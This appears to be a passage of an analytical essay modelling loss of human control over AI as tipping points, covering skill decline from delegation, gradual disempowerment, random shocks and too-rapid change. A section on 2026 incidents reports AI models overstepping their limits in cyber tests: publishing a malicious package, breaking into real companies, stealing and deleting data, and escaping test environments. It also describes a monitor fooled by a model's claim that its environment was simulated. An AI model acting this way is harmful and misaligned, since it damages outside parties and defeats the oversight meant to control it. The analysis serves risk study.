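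The hysteresis in these equations is so extreme that the dependent state remains stable even if $K$ falls to zero, because social pressure keeps everyone delegating to an AI that can do nothing. This is hard to believe, since real people would notice. Park, Kim and Han emphasise slow relearning more, and write that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Their equation does not support this. They say skill takes about 2,000 time units to climb from zero to one half once AI is gone, but solving the first equation with their baseline rates gives about 92, and their own sensitivity analysis gives a recovery time of 77.8. Under full delegation, skill takes about 150 time units to fall from full mastery to 1 per cent, so recovery is no slower than the loss if people stop delegating.

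### What the skill data can test

Park, Kim and Han take their forgetting rates from four studies of people who relied on automation:

| Group and skill | Loss of skill assumed | Exposure | Fitted forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with GPT-4, unassisted exams | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Doctors with AI-assisted colonoscopy, finding growths without it | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week |
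| Users of satellite navigation, spatial memory | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month |
| Airline pilots, awareness of their situation | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month |

Each rate is calculated as $\beta = -\ln(1 - \text{loss})/\text{time}$. With one measurement and one adjustable number per study, the model fits any measurement perfectly, and the paper acknowledges that this leaves no data to test it. Two of the losses are also rough conversions. The 38 per cent is the share of pilots who failed the tasks, not the share of skill the average pilot lost, and the 30 per cent comes from a correlation between navigation use and memory. These studies are reasonable evidence that people lose skills they delegate. But the formula assumes steady decay at a constant level of delegation, so it would fit just as well if no threshold existed.

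The larger test uses PISA, the OECD's international tests of 15-year-olds. The OECD average in mathematics fell from 500 points in 2003 to 472 in 2022. Park, Kim and Han fitted their first equation to 102 scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption in place of delegation to AI. With three shared parameters, the equation accounts for about 95 per cent of the variation in scores. It scores better than an exponential curve with 16 parameters and straight lines with 30 on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters.

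That comparison overstates the model's advantage. The count of three parameters leaves out the starting value that an equation of this kind needs for each country, presumably taken from that country's early scores. On the OECD average alone, where all the models have two parameters, its lead over a simple logistic decline is small. The equation also has an advantage there because it uses the actual history of internet adoption, while the other models use only the date.

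More importantly, the fit does not use the second equation at all. Delegation enters as data, so the loop between falling skill and rising delegation is missing, and so is $K$. A good fit therefore cannot show that the threshold exists. The fitted rates have an awkward consequence of their own. At a constant level of adoption, the equation has its equilibrium near

$$H = 1 - \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{D}{1-D},$$

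and with $\alpha = 0.013$ and $\beta = 0.004$ this reaches zero at an adoption of about 76 per cent. Most rich countries are past that. Taken literally, the model implies that their pupils will eventually lose almost all mathematical skill because of the internet, though so slowly that halving it would take around two centuries.

New scores are a better check than the old ones. The fitted rates imply that the OECD average fell by another four or five points between 2022 and 2025. In September 2026 the OECD reported sharp declines in mathematics and reading across its member countries, which matches the predicted direction. But *PISA 2025* (Downes, 2026) notes that the announcement mentions socio-economic factors and digital distraction as well as AI use. Because these are all plausible causes, the decline is weak evidence for any one of them.

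To place real AI systems on the scale, Park, Kim and Han divide a system's benchmark score by that of human experts, cap the ratio at 1, and average the results over four tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 0.86, just above the simulations' threshold of 0.85, or 0.83 with a less generous estimate of its bar exam result. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, scores 0.96. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that society crossed the threshold more than three years ago.

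The simulated time steps don't correspond to any particular number of months, so the collapse could still be under way and this is not a refutation. An exam ratio is also a poor measure of $K$. The equations depend on whether people hand over a task, and a system can pass a medical exam without being able to replace a doctor. Because the ratio is capped at 1, it also cannot show AI passing the point where the skilled state loses stability. *The enrichment paradox* describes its threshold as a hypothesis and states that current evidence supports the forgetting rates but not the two stable states.

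A further, economic objection is that people who delegate one skill can spend the time on another, as they did when they began using calculators for arithmetic. Park, Kim and Han tested this with two skills that share a time budget. Total skill rose slightly above its starting level when AI was good at only one skill and people put all the freed time into the other. When AI was good at both, both skills collapsed. For the agency, then, much depends on whether inspectors can shift to some part of inspection that AI does badly. Losing a skill also threatens control only if people need that skill to direct, correct or stop AI.

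### A critical intensity of AI use

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, derives a true fold. The state is *adaptive capacity* $z$, the ability to cope with unfamiliar problems, on a scale from 0 to 1. People maintain it by exploring, which means diagnosing problems, trying alternatives and correcting their own errors. With some symbols changed, exploration is

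$$e = e_0 - k a,$$

where $a$ is the intensity of AI use and $k$ measures how far AI replaces exploration. Capacity then follows

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \eta\, e\, z^{\theta}(1-z) - \rho(1-e)z, \qquad \theta > 1.$$

Exploration builds capacity at rate $\eta$, and routine work wears it down at rate $\rho$. Apart from $z = 0$, the equilibria satisfy

$$z^{\theta-1}(1-z) = \frac{\rho(1-e)}{\eta e}.$$

The left side is a hump. It starts at zero, rises to a peak, and returns to zero at $z = 1$. The right side does not depend on $z$, so it is a horizontal line across the hump, and the line rises as exploration falls. While the line is below the peak, it cuts the hump twice. The cut at higher capacity is the stable equilibrium and the other is the boundary. Once the line clears the peak, both are gone and capacity falls towards zero from any starting point. Call the height of the peak $\bar{h}$. The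 critical levels of exploration and AI use are then

$$e_c = \frac{\rho}{\rho + \eta\bar{h}}, \qquad a_c = \frac{e_0 - e_c}{k}, \qquad \bar{h} = \frac{(\theta-1)^{\theta-1}}{\theta^{\theta}}.$$

Battu illustrates this with $\theta = 2$, $\eta = 4$, $\rho = 1$, $e_0 = 0.85$ and $k = 0.6$, which are not estimated from data. With these values, the peak is 0.25, the critical level of exploration is 0.5, and the good state vanishes when AI use exceeds 0.583. At $a = 0.5$, just below that limit, people still have a capacity of 0.71.

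The same equation also produces hysteresis, but in this example only after a lot of exposure. If AI is withdrawn completely, people recover their capacity without a special retraining programme unless they have lost nearly all of it, with the boundary at 0.046. Falling that far from the normal level would take about five time units of maximum AI use, where one time unit is long enough for an entirely unused capacity to fall by 63 per cent.

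The fold requires $\theta > 1$, which means that capacity helps to rebuild capacity. An organisation that still has mentors and working routines then gains more from an hour of exploration than one that has lost them. This is plausible for inspectors, who learn much of their trade from colleagues. If $\theta$ is 1 or less, capacity declines smoothly as AI use rises, without a jump. The sign of $k$ matters even more, because an AI system that makes its users form a diagnosis before it offers an answer could increase exploration, and more AI use would then strengthen the good state.

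Other models of human dependence on AI also produce thresholds only under some conditions. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines a model in which accurate AI advice discourages people from producing the shared knowledge on which the advice depends. The model has two stable states only if human knowledge and AI advice strongly complement each other and people cut their own effort sharply as AI improves. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) find a fold for one range of parameters and lasting oscillations for another. They say that whether AI causes irreversible cognitive decline is an open empirical question. Models with folds are easy to write down, so the existence of many such models is little evidence that real thresholds exist.

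Battu proposes an experiment that could test for such a threshold. Researchers would randomly assign teams to reach the same final level of AI use by different paths, with some working up to it and others starting with heavy use and cutting back. All the teams would then work on unfamiliar problems without AI. If only present use matters, they should end up performing alike. If the teams with a history of heavy use stay worse, and a burst of retraining closes the gap for good, that would be evidence of two stable states. The waiting period has to be long, because slow recovery looks like hysteresis at first. Experiments that only withdraw AI and find worse performance, including some from 2026 that *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites, show that people lose skill but cannot show whether they have crossed a threshold.

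### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the best-known non-mathematical scenario of slow loss, argues that people could lose control over their future without any AI system seizing power. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A government that needs its citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers has a reason to keep them reasonably content, but that reason weakens as AI takes over the work. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those outcomes more effectively than people did.

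The losses also reinforce each other. Companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to influence governments, which have less reason to resist once they no longer depend on taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to secure their own survival.

Does this require a threshold? Mutual reinforcement is necessary for one but not sufficient. Suppose that each unit of influence people lose over the economy costs them a further $k$ units by way of politics and culture, and that this repeats. An initial loss of one unit then grows to

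$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

if $k$ is below 1. With $k = 0.5$ the loss doubles, and with $k = 0.9$ it grows tenfold. It still comes to a halt in both cases, and people who win back the original unit also win back the rest. Only if $k$ exceeds 1 over some range does each round of losses outgrow the previous one and carry society to a different state. Nobody has measured anything like $k$, and Kulveit and colleagues list thresholds and tipping points among the questions for future research.

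Their worst outcome does not need a threshold. If AI did nearly all the work, people might have almost no influence even at equilibrium, and society could reach that point by tracking the equilibrium as it shifts, without ever tipping. But a steady decline does not by itself explain why the loss would be permanent. That requires either a second stable state or some reason why nobody could reduce the use of AI again, such as competition between countries that would put the first to do so at a disadvantage. A reform that preserves some human influence would be about as useful in ten years as it is now if the decline is steady, but it may come too late if there is a threshold.

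*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a threshold at which rebuilding human expertise would cost so much more than continuing to rely on AI that no institution would rationally pay for it. The paper leaves open where this threshold lies, but makes it depend on how deeply institutions have delegated and how fast AI improves. Because the speed of change can move this threshold, it is not purely a critical level.

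### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as onlookers. Groups that lost out from new technology have fought back before. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global and uniform, because the European Union regulates more strictly than the United States and China's government tightly controls deployment.

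In the threshold test, the resistance in this objection acts as a restoring force because it grows as people lose influence. If it is strong enough, it can push the fold to a higher level of AI use or remove it. But Jedlička also expects an abrupt change in society, a "social singularity", set off by the mere anticipation of very powerful AI and strong enough to redirect how people develop and govern the technology. That would also be a tipping point, possibly toward more human control.

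Kulveit and colleagues have a good reply, because their argument is largely about why resistance would stop working. A strike is powerful when an employer needs the strikers, and a protest can bring down a government when soldiers refuse to fire on the crowd. Replacing workers and soldiers with AI weakens both kinds of resistance, so the restoring force shrinks as the forcing rises, just as $s$ does in the running example. They also consider whether people could use one system to correct another, such as the state to restrain companies, but this works less well if the state is also becoming independent of its citizens. Differences between countries might do more to delay the outcome than to prevent it if cautious countries lose wealth and military power to the others.

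Jedlička concedes much of this. Governments may suppress revolts and emerge stronger, the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and having escaped earlier technological traps does not guarantee that societies will escape this one. The paper does not say under what conditions resistance would prevail. It still exposes a gap in the case for gradual disempowerment, which depends on human leverage falling faster than people's determination to use it rises, because neither side has measured these rates.

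Researchers could test part of this by comparing industries at different stages of automation to see whether strikes succeed less often where AI does more of the work. They could also compare organisations that have cut back their use of AI with others that are only now reaching the same level. If the organisations that cut back regain their former influence over decisions, the decline so far is reversible. If they still have not done so after several years, the threshold version of the argument becomes much more credible.

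## Testing for a shock that overwhelms a working system

Suppose AI capability stops rising and the agency's inspectors keep all their skills. If the agency still loses control, a disturbance must have pushed it over the boundary. An analyst can test a scenario for this route by holding the forcing constant and removing the disturbance. If the agency then keeps control, the disturbance was the cause.

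The disturbance can be a single large shock or an unlucky run of small ones. Feudel, in *Rate-induced tipping in ecosystems and climate*, calls the first shock-induced tipping and the second noise-induced tipping. One example of shock-induced tipping is a coral reef hit by two cyclones and an epidemic that killed most of its sea urchins. The North Sea floor may be an example of noise-induced tipping, since dominance shifted there between a brittle star and a burrowing shrimp in the late 1990s without any significant change in conditions. The margin against a single shock is how far the system can be pushed before it tips, while the margin against a run of small disturbances is the expected time until they tip it.

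### One large shock

In the running example with $s = 1$ and $r = 0$, the smallest fatal shock is 2, the distance from the equilibrium at $-1$ to the boundary at $+1$. With more than one state variable, the direction of a shock matters as well as its size. An agency might cope with losing a third of its staff but fail under a sudden surge in new cases. Halekotte and Feudel (2020) look for the smallest push that takes a system out of its basin in *Minimal fatal shocks in multistable complex networks*. The length of this push measures the system's stability, and its direction shows where the system is weak. In both plant–pollinator networks and the British power grid, the weakest parts were tree-like branches. A shock smaller than the minimum can never tip the system from its equilibrium, and a larger one does so only if it points towards a nearby part of the boundary (*Stability threshold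 approach for complex dynamical systems*, 2015).

Comparing those two shocks requires deciding how many unexamined cases are as bad as one lost inspector, and there is no natural scale for this. Morr, Kuehn and Datseris (2025), in *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems*, use straight-line distance but note that variables of different kinds may need weights. The choice of weights can change which shock counts as the smallest.

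Some shocks push the system away from the boundary. *The enrichment paradox* simulated human skill with AI capability set at 0.9. Mean skill was 0.127 when AI never failed and 0.346 when it was unavailable a quarter of the time, because the outages made people practise. A disaster might similarly prompt governments to act. Gardels quotes Stuart Russell as saying that the head of an AI company expects governments to step in only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The executive considers that the best case, but it would be so only if oversight survived the disaster.

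### Many small disturbances

To represent a stream of small disturbances, add a random term to the running example:

$$dg = (g^2 - s + r)\,dt + \sigma\,dW.$$

Here $dW$ stands for random pushes that follow a bell curve and are independent from one moment to the next. The noise size $\sigma$ is roughly how far these pushes would shift the gap in one unit of time if nothing resisted them.

The ball-in-a-landscape picture now becomes a calculation. The height of the landscape is a function $V(g)$ whose downhill slope equals the restoring force, which here gives $V(g) = (s-r)g - g^3/3$. Kramers' formula, which Berglund (2011) reviews in *Kramers' law*, estimates the mean time until noise carries the ball over the hilltop:

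$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \approx \frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{V''(g_-)\,|V''(g_+)|}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{V(g_+)-V(g_-)}{\sigma^2/2}\right).$$

The escape time is $\tau$, and $\mathbb{E}[\tau]$ is its average. The valley floor is at $g_-$ and the hilltop is at $g_+$. The second derivative $V''$ measures how sharply the landscape curves at each point. The numerator of the exponent is the barrier's height, and $\sigma^2/2$ is the strength of the noise.

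With $s = 1$ and $r = 0$, the valley floor is at height $-2/3$ and the hilltop at $+2/3$, so the barrier is $4/3$ high. The curvatures are $2$ and $-2$. The formula reduces to $\pi e^{8/(3\sigma^2)}$, which gives:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Mean escape time | Chance of escape within 100 units of time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 200 | 39% |
| 0.6 | about 5,200 | 2% |
| 0.4 | about 54 million | 2 in a million |

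The formula is an approximation for weak noise, and its error shrinks as the noise gets weaker. At $\sigma = 0.8$, the formula gives 200, while an exact calculation gives about 220.

Escape times vary so much because the ball has to climb the whole way against the restoring force. A few pushes in the right direction are not enough, since the ball rolls back between them. Each stretch of time is like a fresh attempt with a small, fixed chance of success. That chance falls exponentially as the barrier gets higher, so the average number of attempts rises exponentially.

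Because each attempt starts afresh, the risk of failure also does not depend on how long the system has already survived. At $\sigma = 0.8$, an agency that has just survived 200 units of time is as likely to fail in the next 200 as it was at the start. A long record without failure is reassuring only because it suggests that the noise is weak or the barrier is high.

Quoting an escape time for a real institution would be unwise, because halving the noise from 0.8 to 0.4 multiplies the calculated time by about 270,000, and nobody can measure the disturbances to AI oversight to within a factor of two. The formula is better for judging roughly whether ordinary disturbances are small enough to ignore. In the example, they are small enough at a noise level of 0.4 but not at 0.8.

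### An early collapse in simulated populations

*The enrichment paradox* provides a test case. In its deterministic model, the state in which people keep full skill and delegate nothing stays stable until AI capability $K$ reaches 1. Park, Kim and Han also ran a random version with 100 simulated people. At each step, each person randomly either delegates or practises. Everyone's skill also changes at random, typically by 0.01, as does the share of work they delegate, typically by 0.005. Mean skill after 200 steps, averaged over 50 runs, was 0.594 at $K = 0.85$, 0.162 at $K = 0.90$ and 0.045 at $K = 0.95$.

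So these populations collapse well below the deterministic threshold. *The enrichment paradox* attributes this to noise, which would make the collapse an example of noise-induced tipping.

The starting conditions explain it better. The simulated people do not begin in the skilled state. They begin with about 80 per cent skill and 10 per cent delegation. With the paper's baseline rates, the deterministic equations let delegation $D$ shrink only while skill $H$ satisfies

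$$H > K + D.$$

Because skill cannot exceed 1, the condition can never hold if $D$ starts at 0.1 and $K$ is 0.9 or more, so delegation keeps growing until skill collapses, even without noise. Solving the same equations numerically from this starting point gives a collapse at any $K$ above roughly 0.745.

The paper's supplement supports the same conclusion. It reports a threshold of about 0.85 both with and without noise. It also describes a population that starts with 95 per cent skill and 2 per cent delegation and stays near full skill until $K$ reaches 1. (With the baseline rates, the equations give about 0.95 for that start, but the contrast remains.) The early and late collapses differ in the population's starting levels of skill and delegation.

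The random simulation seems to preserve more skill than the deterministic equations. At $K = 0.85$, 59 per cent of full skill remains after 200 steps in the simulation, compared with less than 1 per cent in the equations. Several features of the simulation may explain this, though it is not clear how much each contributes. AI is unavailable in 5 per cent of steps and can do only 70 per cent of tasks, a limit that the published equations do not contain. People also differ from one another, and Park, Kim and Han note that those who delegate little keep their skill and raise the average.

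Noise of this size may be enough to cause tipping by itself, depending on $K$. At $K = 0.85$, the unstable equilibrium on the boundary is at 94 per cent skill and 9 per cent delegation. Noise would make delegation in a fully skilled population fluctuate by only one or two percentage points, so few people should cross the boundary in 200 steps. At $K = 0.95$, that equilibrium is at 98 per cent skill and 3 per cent delegation, and noise might well be enough. Running the model with noise from full skill, and without noise from 80 per cent skill, would settle the question. The code is public, so both runs would take little effort.

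An analyst should check where a scenario starts before attributing the loss of skills to a shock. A society that already delegates a tenth of its work may be past the boundary, in which case it will lose its skills even without a shock.

### When large shocks are not rare enough

Kramers' formula assumes that very large pushes practically never happen. Under a bell curve, a push ten times the typical size is so unlikely that only a long conspiracy of small ones can carry the system out. Many real disturbances have heavy tails, meaning that their frequency falls slowly with size. For these, Imkeller and Pavlyukevich (2004), in *First exit times of solutions of non-linear stochastic differential equations*, prove a very different law. When large jumps become rarer as a power $\alpha$ of their size, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 2, the mean escape time across a boundary on one side is about

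$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \approx \alpha\left(\frac{a}{\varepsilon}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $a$ is the distance to the boundary and $\varepsilon$ the scale of the noise. The exponential has gone, and so has the height of the barrier. The system leaves in one jump and never has to climb.

Their work grew out of an analysis of Greenland ice cores, whose record of abrupt warmings fitted noise with $\alpha$ near 1.75. With that value, halving the noise multiplies the escape time by 3.4, compared with 270,000 under a bell curve in the running example.

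Somewhat lighter tails restore only part of the protection. Imkeller, Pavlyukevich and Wetzel (2007), in *First exit times for Lévy-driven diffusions with exponentially light jumps*, studied jumps whose frequency falls exponentially with size, or faster. Escape times become exponentially long again, but large jumps still cause the escapes, however light the tail. If the tail is light enough, an escape results from several large jumps combined rather than from one. The escape time still depends on the distance to the boundary and not on the height of the barrier.

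What counts as a safety margin depends on the size of the disturbance. Suppose the agency learns to recover twice as fast from ordinary mistakes. In the landscape, the valley becomes steeper and deeper but no wider. This gives excellent protection against a stream of small disturbances but almost none against a rare, enormous one. A more distant boundary or a limit on the size of shocks would help with the latter.

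### Perrier's theorem

Are severe AI losses heavy-tailed? Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to derive such tails from the mathematics of folds. A forcing $\lambda$, such as the computing power devoted to AI, varies at random around a critical level $\lambda_c$. Below that level the loss $Y$ is zero. Above it the system jumps to a distant state $\tilde{x}(\lambda)$, and the loss grows with the size of the jump. The theorem states that for large losses $y$,

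$$\Pr(Y > y) = \Pr(\lambda \ge \lambda_c + \eta(y)), \qquad \eta(y) \to 0 \text{ as } y \to \infty.$$

If this were right, an extreme loss would be about as likely as crossing the threshold at all, and a tiny overshoot would be as dangerous as a large one.

The proof needs a strong assumption, that the jump grows without limit as the forcing falls towards the threshold. Folds do not generally behave like that. In Perrier's example, the landscape $V = x^3 - \lambda x$, the stable equilibrium is at $x = \sqrt{\lambda/3}$, which is zero at the threshold and grows gradually above it. Below the threshold this landscape has no equilibrium, so the safe state is missing too. In a more typical fold, the system falls to another stable state a finite distance away, and the loss is also finite.

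If the example is taken literally, with a loss of $x^2$, then $Y = \lambda/3$ above the threshold, and an extreme loss requires an extreme forcing. The fold passes the forcing's tail on to the loss, so if $\lambda$ follows a bell curve, large losses are as rare as a bell curve implies. This case falls under the second half of the theorem, where $\eta(y)$ grows with $y$, whereas the first half requires $\eta(y)$ to vanish.

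The equation does not hold even if the assumption is true. If the jump is largest just above the threshold, the worst losses come from forcings that barely exceed it, between $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_c + \eta(y)$. The theorem instead uses the forcings above that range. As $y$ grows, the left side falls to zero, while the right side approaches the probability of crossing, which Perrier assumes to be positive. The two sides could agree only if every crossing caused an infinite loss.

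If $\tilde{x}$ grows like $(\lambda - \lambda_c)^{-1/2}$ near the threshold and the loss is $Y = \tilde{x}^2$, then $\Pr(Y > y)$ is roughly $f(\lambda_c)/y$, where $f(\lambda_c)$ is the probability density of the forcing at the threshold. This tail is very heavy, even if the forcing follows a bell curve. A jump that grew without limit could therefore produce heavy-tailed losses, but someone would first have to show that an AI system has such a jump. Until then, the chance of a crossing and the size of the resulting loss need separate estimates.

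### The incidents of 2026

The best recent evidence about actual shocks comes from tests in which AI models broke into real computer systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four such incidents with its Claude models. Each model was asked to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access.

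The model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into third-party accounts and stopped once it identified them as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

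The four incidents comprise seven runs. Six came from a set of about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought internet access was possible, a rate of one in 23,500. A later search of 481 million transcripts found the same seven runs and nothing else of similar severity, a rate of one in 69 million. Both rates are low mainly because the circumstances behind the incidents were rare, so they don't measure how likely the models are to cause harm in those circumstances. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 per cent.

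Other developers and testers had similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had disclosed nine days earlier that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had given it access on purpose, so no misconfiguration was involved.

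Judging by the size of the incidents, Gardels goes too far in reading the OpenAI incident, in which the intruder reached the AI platform Hugging Face, as a sign that the transition to loss of control has begun. In the four Anthropic cases, each model worked alone, pursued only its assigned task, and did not try to hide what it did. These are deviations on the scale of Stix and colleagues. They harmed outsiders, but people could still direct, correct and stop the systems.

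Oversight only partly explains the good outcome. Anthropic discovered the incidents by searching old transcripts, and it didn't find the Opus 4.6 case from January until August. Each run had lasted between 10 and 34 hours. The research model stopped by itself, but it usually continued attacking when Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the transcript, so the good outcome may have been luck.

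### What a survived shock reveals

A system that absorbed these shocks could still be tipped by a much smaller one in another direction. Morr and colleagues define the minimal critical shock as the smallest that can tip the system, and the maximal non-critical shock as the largest from which it can still return. In the running example, the first is 2 and the second is infinite, because a push that puts oversight further ahead of AI does no lasting damage, however large it is.

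The 2026 incidents mostly hit outside companies. They had little effect on what oversight depends on, such as trained staff, access to the systems and the authority to shut them down. If anything, they made oversight safer, because Anthropic afterwards added monitors and tightened its test environments. They are therefore almost useless for measuring the distance to the boundary.

Even if they were four independent draws from the kind of shock that could be fatal, surviving all four would be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a 53 per cent chance that any given shock of this kind is fatal. The sizes of past shocks are not much better as a guide, because four observations cannot show whether sizes follow a heavy-tailed power law or fall off exponentially. The chance that the next shock is more than ten times larger than the largest of the four is 2 per cent under a power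 law with exponent 1 and 0.1 per cent under an exponential distribution.

We can learn slightly more from how long a system takes to recover than from whether it recovers, because a system that lands near the boundary moves away slowly. In the running example, oversight needs 1.5 units of time to return to within 0.1 of its equilibrium after a shock of 1, 2.9 units after a shock of 1.9, and 5.3 units after a shock of 1.999. An unusually slow recovery would therefore be evidence of a very near miss, but of little else.

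### Failures that happen together

The four incidents were also not independent. They all happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and misconfiguration had left internet access open in each. Statistically, they may be closer to one event than to four, and surviving one event rules out very little.

The same problem undermines the escape times. Suppose disturbances to oversight come from 100 AI deployments, each of which typically shifts the gap by 0.04 per unit of time. If the disturbances are independent, they mostly cancel, so the total noise is $\sqrt{100} \times 0.04 = 0.4$ and the mean escape time is 54 million. If all 100 deployments fail together and in the same direction, they shift the gap by 4, which is twice the smallest fatal shock. Even a correlation of only 3 per cent between the deployments raises the noise to 0.8 and reduces the mean escape time to 200.

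Disturbances can also be correlated over time, but Kramers' formula assumes they are not. *Chaotic Kramers' Law* (2025) extends the formula to disturbances produced by a chaotic process rather than by pure chance, provided that the process is much faster than the system it disturbs. A flaw that goes unnoticed from January to August is too slow to meet this condition.

AI deployments can fail together for many reasons. Copies of one model share its faults, and different models may share training methods, suppliers and test environments. Safeguards can also fail along with the system they guard. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. With that reasoning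 removed, it flagged about 50 per cent. The same faulty reasoning had led the model to attack and the monitor to let the attack pass, so multiplying their separate failure rates would have badly understated the risk of both failing at once.

An analyst should therefore look for shared causes before using any escape time. If one cause could disable many systems or safeguards at once, the analyst should include the combined effect of those failures in the scenario as a single large shock and compare its size with the distance to the boundary.

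## Testing for change that is too fast

A loss-of-control scenario is rate-induced if people would have kept control had the same rise in AI capability taken longer. To test for this, an analyst varies the duration of the rise while keeping its start and end fixed. If people lose control at every duration, the cause is a threshold. If they never lose it, speed is not the cause and the analyst should look for a shock.

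A system can fail in this way even though every level of AI capability it passes through would be safe if held, because a level's safety depends on the state of the system when it gets there. In the running example with $s = 1$, when capability is held at 3, oversight above 2 improves until it reaches its equilibrium at 4, while oversight below 2 decays. If capability rises slowly from 0 to 3, an agency's oversight is close to 4 when capability reaches 3, and the agency is safe. If the same rise happens overnight, oversight is still at 1, its equilibrium when capability was 0, so it decays and the agency loses control.

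### How far a system falls behind

Ashwin and colleagues begin with the simplest model of falling behind. In one dimension, a state $x$ moves toward its equilibrium $\tilde{x}$ at a speed proportional to the distance between them:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -k\,(x - \tilde{x}).$$

If the equilibrium moves away at a constant speed $v$, the distance grows until the pull back, which is $k$ times the distance, equals $v$. After that the system trails by a constant amount:

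$$\text{lag} = \frac{v}{k}.$$

The state then always lags the equilibrium by a time $1/k$. If inspectors close a shortfall at a rate of 25 per cent a year, their agency stays four years behind, however fast AI advances. Whether that lag is a problem depends on how far the equilibrium moves in four years. Its speed $v$ is the speed of the forcing times the equilibrium's shift per unit of forcing.

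In this model the system tips when the lag reaches a *tipping radius* $R$, the distance beyond which it no longer returns. The system is therefore safe as long as $v < kR$. Short bursts create less lag than steady growth because the lag takes time to build up. After time $t$, the lag has reached a share $1 - e^{-kt}$ of its final value. For the agency, this share is 22 per cent after one year and 63 per cent after four.

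The formula can greatly overestimate the critical speed. In the running example, small setbacks fade at a rate of 2 and the boundary is 2 units from the equilibrium, so the formula gives a critical speed of 4, but the true value is 1. The formula assumes that the pull back toward equilibrium gets stronger with distance, but in the example oversight can never close the gap faster than 1 unit per unit of time. Ashwin and colleagues get the right answer by replacing the radius of 2 with an "effective" radius of 0.5, which they can do only because they already know the answer. Even an analyst who knew exactly where the boundary was and measured how quickly an agency recovers from small incidents could overestimate the speed of change the agency can withstand by a factor of four.

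### The basin-instability test

A quicker test doesn't require choosing a speed of change. The analyst starts the system at the equilibrium for the old level of forcing, switches the forcing to the new level at once, holds it there, and sees where the system ends up. If it ends up anywhere other than the new equilibrium, the old equilibrium lies outside the new one's basin of attraction, which is called basin instability. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* defines basin instability for a whole path of forcing, so the analyst should check every pair of earlier and later levels along the rise, not just the two ends.

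A system that fails the test tips if the change is instant and tracks its equilibrium if the change is slow enough, so at least one critical speed lies in between. The test shows how large a rise has to be before speed matters, but finding the critical speed requires a simulation or an exact solution.

The running example fails the test for any rise larger than 2, such as the overnight rise from 0 to 3.

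*On Conditions for Rate-induced Tipping in Multi-Dimensional Dynamical Systems* (2018) shows that a system with several state variables can pass the test at every pair of levels and still tip at some intermediate speed. *Rethinking the Definition of Rate-Induced Tipping* (Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau, 2021) explains a stricter condition that rules this out. The condition requires a region around the moving equilibrium that only expands, that the system never leaves, and that ends up inside the basin of the final equilibrium. Such a region is hard to find for an agency whose backlog and staff skills both matter, so simulating the rise at many speeds is more practical.

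Where a system also has a fold, the size of the rise in forcing determines whether the speed of the rise matters. Ritchie and colleagues show this with a simple model in which the equilibrium shifts as the forcing rises. In this model, small rises never cause tipping, and rises that go past the fold and stay there always do. Rises in between cause tipping only if they are faster than a critical speed, which is lower for larger rises.

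### A burst of growth

Steady growth faster than 1 always tips the running example, because no equilibrium is left. A burst that ends in time does not. Let oversight start at rest with $s = 1$ and no growth, so that the gap is −1, and then let capability grow at a speed $r$ above 1. The gap reaches +1, the boundary that applies once growth stops, after a time

$$T = \frac{2}{\sqrt{r-1}}\,\arctan\frac{1}{\sqrt{r-1}}.$$

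This is the point of no return, since beyond it even a complete halt in AI progress comes too late.

| Growth speed $r$ | Time to the point of no return | Capability added by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| 1.25 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 3.14 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 2.1 |
| instant jump | 0 | 2 |

At $r = 2$, the system reaches the point of no return after 1.57 units of time, when AI has gained 3.14 units of capability. At $r = 0.5$, the same gain takes 6.28 units of time. The gap then never rises above −0.71, and it returns to −1 when growth stops. An instant jump in capability tips the system only if the jump exceeds 2 units.

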